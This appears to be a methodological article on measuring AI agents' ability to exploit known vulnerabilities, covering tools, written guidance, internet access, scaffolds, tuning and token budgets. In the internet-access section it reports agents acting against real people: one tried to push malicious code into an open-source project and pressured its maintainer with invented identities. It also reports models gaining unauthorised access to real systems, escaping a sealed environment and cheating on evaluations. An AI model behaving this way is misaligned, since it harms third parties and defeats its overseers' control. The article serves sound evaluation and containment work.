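Agents do not always use the tools they are given. CAI, one of the three scaffolds in the study of 80 CVEs, came with a set of specialised security tools, but its agents used none of them. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to find out whether an agent tried its tools, because a list of installed tools shows only what was available.

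Adding a missing tool and rerunning all the agents directly tests whether its absence caused the failures. If several agents then exploit a target that none could exploit before, the failure came from the test setup. A cheaper check is to run the reference exploit with only the agent's tools before any trials. This would reveal, for example, a target that needs a browser the agent doesn't have.

### Written procedures and fair elicitation

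An evaluator can also give the agent written instructions on how an expert would approach the task. a16z crypto tried this on its set of 20 past thefts from Ethereum programs. Its agent succeeded on 14 with the written procedures, which the team calls skills, up from 2 at baseline.

To produce the skills, the team had an AI analyse each of the 20 incidents. It then turned the analyses into a list of common patterns, a step-by-step workflow for examining a program, and templates for several kinds of attack. The team generalised the patterns to avoid fitting them too closely to individual cases, but the skills still covered every type of flaw in the test.

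The procedures therefore came from the test cases themselves, so the 70% is not a fair estimate of how the agent would do on a new target. An attacker can study past attacks, but not one that has yet to be devised. The team acknowledged this, explaining that it wanted to measure the most that written knowledge could add. It said that further experiments would have to show whether the skills work on other programs.

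In a fairer test, the evaluator would write the procedures from thefts before a certain date and test the agent only on later ones. That would match what a real attacker could know, and any gain would count as ordinary elicitation. With only 20 cases, though, each half would be too small to measure anything but a very large effect.

The team concludes that the main obstacle is the complexity of multi-step attacks, not a lack of knowledge. The six cases the agent still failed fit this conclusion, because in the failures the team describes, the agent left out a crucial step or rejected a sound plan after underestimating the profit. The other results fit less well, because the agent solved 12 more cases once it had the written knowledge.

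The team also reports that the agent correctly identified the flaw in every failed case. But they had already told it in the prompt to look for a price-manipulation flaw in a particular program, which made the search much easier. On EVMbench, most failures seem to have come from not finding the flaw. Whether finding or exploiting a flaw is harder for an agent depends on the targets and on how much the prompt reveals.

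Written guidance can also lower a score. In a16z crypto's early runs, the wording of the skills sometimes led the agent to refuse the task, and the team had to rephrase it. Evaluators comparing results with and without guidance should count refusals in both cases, because a change in how often the model refuses can look like a change in ability.

### Internet access

Real attackers can download tools, read manuals and look up how others exploited the same flaw. An agent without internet access can't, so an offline test may understate what an attacker could achieve with the model. But for known vulnerabilities, many of the answers are also online, and a16z crypto found that its agent looked up the original thefts. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

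It is hard to tell how much web access changes results on known vulnerabilities. The GPT-4 agent in the 2024 study could search the web and AXE could not go online, but neither team varied web access by itself. When a16z crypto closed its leak, it changed several restrictions at once.

Internet access can also put other people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations.

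In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs it made. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35 of the 122 total runs.

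These tests used simulated networks rather than single known vulnerabilities, but the causes are relevant to both. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to the agent within the intended limits. AISI thinks that such near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Leaving out a necessary fact can therefore make a test more dangerous as well as less accurate. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, which had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

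The incident also affected the measurement. One agent left public messages, accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Each trial is supposed to start afresh, but resetting the target doesn't ensure this if agents can leave one another material online. Such trials are not independent, so an evaluator can't count ten of them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

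Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which the company had disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester had mistakenly left internet access on, while the prompt told the model it had none. According to Anthropic, the earliest incident dated from April, but it only began the transcript review that uncovered them on 23 July, so for about three months the company did not know the real conditions of some of its own tests.

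ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that one testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If several companies rely on one evaluator, a fault in its setup can affect the results for all their models. Taking the test offline does not fully solve the problem, since OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an environment meant to be sealed.

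AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access, which is no longer the default. New monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task while a test is running. AISI also reconsidered the design of its tests, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond what it was asked to do. The promised changes included extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works.

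Anthropic now asks outside testers of its pre-release models to follow similar rules. By default, the test environment is sealed except for its connection to the model, and testers have to verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. In the prompt, they should tell the agent not to use the internet rather than say that there is no internet, which may be false.

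These precautions seem clearly worthwhile for tests on known vulnerabilities, where the agent rarely needs the open internet except for tools and documentation. But they give the evaluator more work, because someone must install beforehand any program the agent will need and cannot download. If a program is missing, every agent may fail on the targets that need it. Local copies of standard tools and manuals would reduce this problem without giving the agent access to published exploits or other people's systems.

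Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare, because the agent now has different tools and explicit limits. When a monitor stops a run, the evaluator needs to record that separately. Counting the run as an ordinary failure could understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have gone on to exploit the target by permitted means.

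## Choosing and tuning the scaffold

After deciding what information and tools the agent gets, the evaluator still has to choose a scaffold, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of model. In *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026), a benchmark for vulnerability discovery, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35% of tasks with one scaffold and 4% with another. An evaluator who tried only the second scaffold would have greatly underestimated the model.

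### The main designs

Most scaffolds for security work follow one of four designs: a single loop, a planner with executors, a team of specialists, or an unmodified general coding agent. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 open-source security scaffolds and two general coding agents on 22 web challenges. All of them used DeepSeek v3.2 and attempted each challenge twice. Harder challenges earned more points, and the maximum score over both runs was 130.

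In a single loop, one model instance does all the work and sees the whole history, so nothing gets lost in handovers. But the history grows with every step, and the model can overlook an early clue and keep following a wrong lead. Many scaffolds therefore shorten the history. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a "compaction" tool let models keep track of more history within a fixed context window. Cruder methods can hurt performance. H-Pentest, one of the 13 scaffolds, keeps only the latest 6,400 tokens. It lost key information on the harder challenges and scored 48.

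A planner with executors is meant to fix poor planning. In the version that *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes, a planner keeps the overall picture and hands out subtasks, an executor runs the commands, and the planner revises the plan using a summary of the results. The design depends on that summary. In the scaffold sub-agent-autopt, which scored 32, the executor reported too little about its failures, so the planner could hand out almost the same task again. Another scaffold, newmapta, sometimes planned too early, before it had looked at the target, and its plans were then so general that they could have been part of the original prompt.

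In a team of specialists, each instance has its own role, such as exploring the site or writing the exploit. Each instance has a shorter history, and several can try different routes at once, so one dead end doesn't have to use up the whole trial. But the instances have to coordinate, and H-Pentest's three supervising planners sometimes gave the executor conflicting advice. CTFSOLVER, which had the highest score in the study (88), largely avoids this problem. One instance explores the site and suggests lines of attack, then several identical instances pursue different suggestions in parallel with little communication. In LuaN1aoAgent (83), the instances share a structured record of tasks and findings instead of passing messages.

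The developers of general coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have already put a lot of work into memory, file handling and recovery from errors, so an evaluator may need to add only a short prompt. With only a short prompt added, Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code scored 69 in Peng and colleagues' study. Nine of the 13 security scaffolds scored lower than both. Two of the 13 were built on these same two agents. The one based on Kimi CLI scored 77 and the one based on Claude Code scored 68, but with two runs per challenge, differences that small from the plain versions could easily be luck.

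Peng and colleagues conclude that a scaffold's design matters less than how well it manages memory and divides the work. More structure may still make an agent more reliable. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a comparison from the Politecnico di Torino, found that more structure improved consistency between runs rather than peak ability.

Scaffolds can also cause failures. Eight of the 13 produced a false flag on at least one challenge, and an agent may stop early if it mistakes a false flag for the real one. Some scaffolds look up written security knowledge during a trial, which can mislead the model when the material doesn't fit the target. Removing this feature raised one scaffold's score from 42 to 57. But on the one challenge built around a known CVE, about 57% of trials identified the right CVE and then failed to produce a working exploit. Peng and colleagues think a library of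 tested exploits would help there, though the result would then depend on the library as much as on the model.

### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) ran two models in both a custom scaffold and a commercial coding agent. Its 40 targets are flaws for which organizations had paid a reward, or "bug bounty". In the exploit task, the agent gets the source code and details of the flaw, and must write an exploit that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one. In the patch task, it must repair the flaw. The custom scaffold sends commands to a terminal in a single loop, with a limit of 50 model calls. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

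| Model | Scaffold | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom loop | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | Custom loop | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90.0% |

The coding agents were far better at patching with both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that special tools for reading and editing files help with patching but may only complicate exploit writing. The exploit results are less clear. The custom loop did better with Claude and worse with o3, but each difference was four targets out of 40, which could be chance. The Claude comparison is also inexact because the custom loop used the "Thinking" version.

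The scaffold also changes how the two models compare. Claude's lead over o3 on exploits is 30 points in the custom loop but 10 when each model runs in its own company's coding agent. Across the benchmark, o3 refused more often in Codex CLI (14.1% of the time) than in the custom loop (0.37%), whose prompt presented the work as a cybersecurity expert's bug bounty. Even so, o3 scored higher on exploits in Codex CLI, and the gap between the two scaffolds might have been larger without the refusals.

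A model can do better in another scaffold than in the one its developer built. *SWE-Test* has 60 tasks in which the agent must construct an input that makes a program take a particular branch in its code. These tasks test part of what it takes to discover a flaw, not the ability to exploit one. In the version where the agent can check its progress, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of the tasks in Claude Code, 16.7% in Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 3.7% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% in Claude Code, 13.3% in its developer's scaffold and none in Terminus 2.

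The number of tool calls doesn't explain the differences between scaffolds. Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls per task in Terminus 2, against 68 in Kimi Code, but passed fewer tasks. The ranking of models also changed with the scaffold. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code (41.7% to 35.0%) but lost to it in Terminus 2 (10.0% to 20.7%). With one trial per task, the gaps between the two models may be due to chance, but both models' scores fell too much from Claude Code to Terminus 2 for chance to explain the drop.

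Shi and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. GLM-5.1 passed 25.0% of the tasks at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. When it could not check its progress, it passed 6.7% at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. The scaffold mattered more than effort for this model, which fell from 23.3% in Claude Code to 1.7% in Terminus 2 at its default setting.

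### How InterCode-CTF scores rose

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level, published in 2023. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the early results. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in the original paper, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in a March 2024 report. EnIGMA, which has interactive tools, solved 72 of 100 later that year. In December, Turtayev and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, solved 81 of 85 without interactive tools.

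Most of the team's changes were simple. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five steps and cut each output to 500 characters. The team kept the full history, allowed longer outputs, installed programs the model had tried to use, and had the model reason before each action. It also raised the limit from 10 turns to 30 and had a stronger model write a plan partway through. When the team undid the changes one at a time, removing the fixed format for the model's replies reduced the number of solved tasks the most, to 73. That format had made the model's commands easier to read correctly. The agent solved 78 tasks without the plan.

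The four headline scores are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. The paper's GPT-4o results give a better comparison. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in the basic scaffold, with ten attempts at each. In the improved scaffold, with GPT-4o also writing the plan, it solved 79 with only five attempts at each, so in the basic scaffold it had failed almost half of the tasks it could solve.

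Even so, 95% probably overestimates how well the agent would do on new challenges of the same kind, because the team scored the scaffold on the same tasks used to develop it. Some answers may also have been in the training data, since an agent told to submit flags without solving the tasks got nine right.

### Asking outsiders to do the elicitation

In March 2025 Palisade invited other teams to enter their own agents in two hacking competitions, to see whether outsiders would get better performance from AI models than a single evaluator does. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the scores and, for some agents, the design time.

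| Agent | Design effort | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 of 20 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | Used as it came, with a prompt | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade's InterCode-CTF agent | About five weeks, on InterCode-CTF | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

In the first competition, an agent that took 500 hours of work solved no more challenges than one that took 17 hours, or than a commercial product with a suitable prompt. But the challenges were too easy to separate the best agents. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved all but one. The teams also chose their own models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

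In the second, harder competition, CAI did much better than Claude Code. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to connect to another machine, which Palisade had not designed its setup to do. The gap may come largely from this missing feature rather than from the 500 hours. Checking that the agent can reach every target is a better first use of an evaluator's time than refining the prompt.

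The competitions had a prize pool of only $7,500, which made them a cheap way for Palisade to find out that it had underestimated what AI agents could do. Finding participants was harder, as only two of the 14 teams Palisade invited to the first competition accepted. None of the nine start-ups it approached took part, though some other entrants volunteered.

### Do custom scaffolds still help?

Models have improved a great deal since those competitions, and there is good evidence that the strongest need less help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code with two of Anthropic's 4.6 models solved every one of RAND's capture-the-flag challenges in under an hour with little guidance. In an earlier study, people with AI assistance almost never solved the harder ones. *Cochise* (2026) accepts that a minimal scaffold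 can be enough for the strongest models, but cites earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds helped smaller models.

Results from software engineering show the same pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus range covers fewer scaffolds, which would narrow it anyway.

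*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) tested five scaffolds with one mid-range model on 33 capture-the-flag challenges. Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, two smaller scaffolds solved 10 each, and CAI solved seven. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which developed CAI, so the team had no obvious reason to favour this result. But the scores partly reflect differences in budget, because CAI stopped after 100 turns or $10 per run and issued 386 commands in total, while Claude Code issued 8,370.

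Some evidence points the other way. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks and found differences of up to 28 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than those in *BountyBench*. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ARTEMIS, a scaffold with a supervisor and a changing set of sub-agents, clearly outperformed Codex although both used GPT-5. ARTEMIS was the only scaffold in that study that could keep working for ten hours.

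A general coding agent seems the best starting point for testing a strong model on a single known vulnerability. An evaluator should switch to a more elaborate scaffold only if it beats that agent on targets set aside for development. A custom scaffold is more likely to be worth the effort if the model is small or the task is very long, such as a ten-hour attack on a real network.

Using more than one scaffold can also be worthwhile. *ReCreate* (2026) reports a test of five scaffolds with the same model on software-engineering issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but together the five solved 184, and only 52 were solvable in all five. So some failures that look like limits of the model may disappear in another scaffold. The gain was smaller in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' test, where the four main scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best alone.

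Some of this gain is probably luck, because five attempts in one scaffold would also solve more challenges than one attempt would. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the four scaffolds again, none solved a challenge that only Codex had solved the first time. To find out whether a second scaffold helps on a target, the evaluator has to compare it with the same number of extra trials in the first.

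### A procedure for tuning

AISI's elicitation protocol treats tuning as an experiment, with a baseline, a pilot study, safeguards against leaking test data, and a record of what didn't work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, builds on that protocol in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which also suggests how to divide the data. Tests of agents are formally outside the guidance's scope, but it states that many of its practices apply to them.

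The evaluator first divides the targets into three groups: two to five for exploration, most of the rest for tuning, and a final group for the reported score. The network suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. For a 40-target benchmark like CVE-Bench, that leaves only 8 to 12 targets for the score. Five successes on ten targets would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%.

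The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. With only 40 targets, it would often be better to tune on a different set, such as older CVEs, and keep all 40 for the final test. The two sets still need to be similar, because a scaffold tuned on simple web flaws might do badly on browser flaws, and the result would understate what the model can do.

The evaluator next sets up a baseline, a simple scaffold that stays unchanged, to compare every later version with. In the pilot, the evaluator runs the baseline on the exploration targets, reads the transcripts, and checks that the model is working properly. The network warns that providers sometimes serve a degraded version of a model, and it recommends comparing early results with published scores.

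The pilot should expose the gross failures, which AISI's protocol also covers: commands the scaffold can't read, tools that crash, a history that overflows, or a prompt that triggers refusals. Testers should fix these before trying clever prompting. In the InterCode-CTF work, a reliable command format let the agent solve eight more tasks, while the planning step added three.

The evaluator starts tuning only after that, ideally making one change at a time and running each version several times, since one trial isn't enough to tell an improvement from luck. The network recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This also helps readers, who need to know how many versions the evaluator tried before choosing one. Finally, the evaluator freezes the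 scaffold and runs it on the test targets.

### What goes wrong when the test targets are also the tuning targets

The network describes tuning on the same items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. One reason is that choosing the version with the best score favors versions that got lucky. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of a scaffold on 40 targets, with one trial per target, and every version has a 50% chance of solving each target. The best of the 20 will still score about 65% on average. If the evaluator reports that score, about 15 points of it are luck and will disappear on new targets.

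Tuning can also build the answers into the scaffold. An evaluator who sees the agent fail on a target may add a hint that solves it, perhaps without noticing how specific the hint is. In an extreme case, a16z crypto gave its agent written procedures drawn from the same 20 thefts the agent then had to reproduce. Some gains from this kind of tuning are real, though, because a repair such as a better command format should also help on new targets.

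The exploits are still real. If the evaluator only wants to know whether these 40 systems can be broken into, tuning on them is reasonable. If the agent still fails on a target after tuning, that is stronger evidence of a real obstacle than an untuned agent's failure. But it is a mistake to present the score as an estimate of how the agent would do on other vulnerabilities.

### When one model gets more tuning than another

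Comparing models is also difficult because a scaffold tuned for one model may not suit another. If an evaluator spends a month adapting prompts and tools to one model and then runs its successor in the same scaffold, the successor may score no higher simply because nobody has adapted the scaffold to it. Similarly, a developer that tunes carefully for its own model but runs a rival's with default settings biases the comparison in its own favour.

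Tuning can also be unequal before the evaluation starts, because a model may have been trained in one of the scaffolds. According to *DCAS* (2026), most published scores for coding agents come from a single scaffold, usually the one the model was trained in. It recommends adding at least one scaffold that the model was not trained in. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations of frontier models in which the models' ranking reversed between scaffolds.

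Using the same scaffold for every model does not fully solve this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring every model the same way, but it lets prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, each should get its own prompts. A fair comparison would then give every model the same tuning effort, with the same development targets and number of versions. Reporting a second score from one simple scaffold would show how much of the difference depends on tuning.

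A shared scaffold, like a missing tool, can make different models fail on the same targets. If the scaffold cuts outputs off after 500 characters, as the original InterCode-CTF scaffold did, any model will miss a clue that comes later in the output.

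## Setting the budget for each attempt

An agent could keep trying indefinitely until it succeeds, so the evaluator also has to decide when each attempt ends. If the limit is too low, the agent can fail on targets it could have exploited. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports GPT-5.5's results on the six AISI capture-the-flag tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them in every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

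### What each limit measures

Evaluators limit turns, tokens, time or money. A turn is one reply from the model, usually with one action. Turn limits are easy to apply, but one turn may be a two-word command and the next a long program. How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on the speed of the provider's servers, so a score can drop when they are busy. Money is what matters to an attacker, but prices change, so Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs.

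Token limits are the most precise, provided the evaluator states which tokens count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count every token the model reads and writes. The model normally re-reads its whole history at every turn, so this total grows much faster than the history itself. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has read about 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, a limit of 50 turns corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million, or about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

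Raising the token limit can have a large effect. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which is not about security, a model passed 1 of 48 runs when it could write at most 115,000 tokens. It had used up its budget before producing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. It also passed all four further runs in which the software enforced the new limit but the instructions still gave the old one, so the improvement seems to have come from the extra tokens rather than from what the model was told about its budget.

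Published results often omit these limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, mostly for benchmarks outside security, and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit. Some of these evaluations may have been run without the limits they left out.

### How compaction makes a long attempt possible

A simple agent fills its context window long before it has used tens of millions of tokens. With compaction, the model summarizes its earlier work when the history reaches a set length, and the scaffold replaces the old turns with the summary. The agent can compact its history as often as necessary. McFadyen and colleagues set the trigger at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the agent gets at least about 380 turns, even if it reads 130,000 tokens on every turn.

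But the summary made at each compaction can leave out a clue that matters later. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on problems where a solution can always be improved, such as making a program faster. At first, the agents improved faster than they would have by restarting repeatedly and keeping the best result. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster than they would have by restarting, and often more slowly. When an agent stops making progress late in a long trial, the cause may be its summaries rather than a lack of skill.

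### The AISI and Irregular study

Until late 2025, larger budgets seldom changed the results of cyber tests. Models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that this had changed. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or a similar method. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less and levelled off sooner.

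In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

Agents could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget for each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on these tasks, however many times the agents tried.

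A single long attempt is not very expensive. Attempts at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times.

AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold, although results differed between models with the same type of scaffold. It also had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. McFadyen and colleagues later analysed ten models on 71 of AISI's tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

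### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a "capability curve", a graph of the score against the budget. The evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of trials by running each trial up to the highest limit and recording how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. The trial then counts as a failure at any limit below that number and as a success at any limit above it. However, METR (2026) points out that an agent that knows it has a week may work differently from one that knows it has a day. Results from a long trial may therefore not match those from a trial with a short limit.

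AISI also compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The number of tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than the exponent implies, so they are only a rough guide, and individual tasks vary a lot.

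Longer tasks need more compute, which helps explain why the curves rise so smoothly, since each increase in the budget brings a few more of these tasks within reach. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more tokens on the same task. A rising curve does not necessarily mean that the agent is reasoning more about each problem.

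It also means that a fixed limit affects the longest tasks first for every agent. If an evaluator gives five agents 5 million tokens each, all five may fail on the same few targets because those targets take longer. The agents would appear to share a weakness, but a larger budget could eliminate these failures.

### How the budget changes time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds with a given probability. AISI uses a probability of 80% and estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task.

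These estimates depend heavily on the budget. For the most capable models in AISI's analysis, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain. In the task set AISI described in its earlier post on time horizons, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a small budget understates their advantage over older models.

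AISI keeps the limit low so that results are comparable over time. Without the low limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The low limit is therefore useful for tracking a trend, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of what an attacker could do with the same model.

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of the newer models' gains. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, to exclude lucky successes. Across their benchmarks, the gains came mainly from reaching more tasks and solving them more reliably. On the cyber tasks, the newer models also used fewer tokens. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a target is out of reach for older models because the newest one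 failed on it.

### The Last Ones

The effect of the budget is easiest to see on a long task, such as the 32-step attack in The Last Ones. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which required no special skill from the operator, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

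The best run in that comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours estimated for the whole attack, so the last ten account for more than half of the time. (AISI's later posts put the total at 20 hours.) A graph of completed steps can therefore flatten because the later steps take longer, even if the agent is working as well as before.

AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a complete attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10. No model AISI tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 20 million, even the strongest would have finished no attacks.

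Other models seem to have stopped for a different reason. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even with a limit of 100 million tokens. A larger budget probably would not have helped it much. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

### One long attempt or several short ones

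An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a target can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. Several independent attempts give the agent more chances to avoid an early mistake, but each one needs enough tokens to succeed.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies fairly little between attempts. If a target usually takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts with 5 million each will probably all fail. Those failures would look like strong evidence that the agent can't solve the target, even though a single longer attempt might have succeeded.

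McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside security, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On TerminalBench, which tests work on the command line, one long attempt solved 65.7% of tasks, while ten attempts with the same total budget solved 72.0%. The difference was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions that need no tools: one attempt solved 41.7% and ten solved 60.6%. The advantage on TerminalBench appeared only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from dividing the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten attempts than with one.

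A few attempts of moderate length may work better than one long attempt or many short ones. On one packing puzzle, Liu, Mang and colleagues found that three attempts of about 33 million tokens each beat both one attempt of 100 million and ten of 10 million. By their rating system, the three attempts together would produce a better solution than the single long one about 82% of the time. The best division will vary by task. For known vulnerabilities, a sensible approach is to run a few very long attempts first, see how many tokens the successful ones used, and set the limit well above that.

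### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular proposed this measure because a low success rate can be misleading when attempts are cheap. One of its challenges involved exploiting a known vulnerability and moving through a network. A model succeeded in only 4.16% of runs, but each success cost $965 on average, which many criminals could afford.

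Failed runs made up nearly all of this cost. A successful run cost $7.15, while the average run cost $40.18, because an agent that fails usually continues until it reaches the limit of 1,000 turns. The estimate may also be based on very little data. One success in 24 runs would give a success rate of 4.16%, and with a sample that small, the true cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

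In an invented example of how the limit affects the cost, an agent makes 100 attempts on one target. Two attempts succeed after spending $4 each, eight after $8, 15 after $15, five after $30 and two after $70. The other 68 never succeed and use the whole budget.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2 | $498 | $249 |
| $10 | 10 | $972 | $97 |
| $20 | 25 | $1,797 | $72 |
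| $50 | 30 | $3,947 | $132 |
| $100 | 32 | $7,387 | $231 |

With a $5 limit, the evaluator pays for 98 failed attempts for every two that succeed. A higher limit lets more attempts finish, so the cost per success falls. Beyond $20, the cost per success rises again, because most of the extra money goes to attempts in which the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from or is pursuing an approach that won't work. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult challenges.

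AISI suggests using the lowest point on this curve to avoid overspending. This is a good way to estimate what an attacker would have to pay, but not to measure the most the agent can do. In the example, the cheapest limit is $20, but a limit of $100 produces seven more successes. In a test with several targets, the successes lost at the cheapest limit could all be on the hardest ones.

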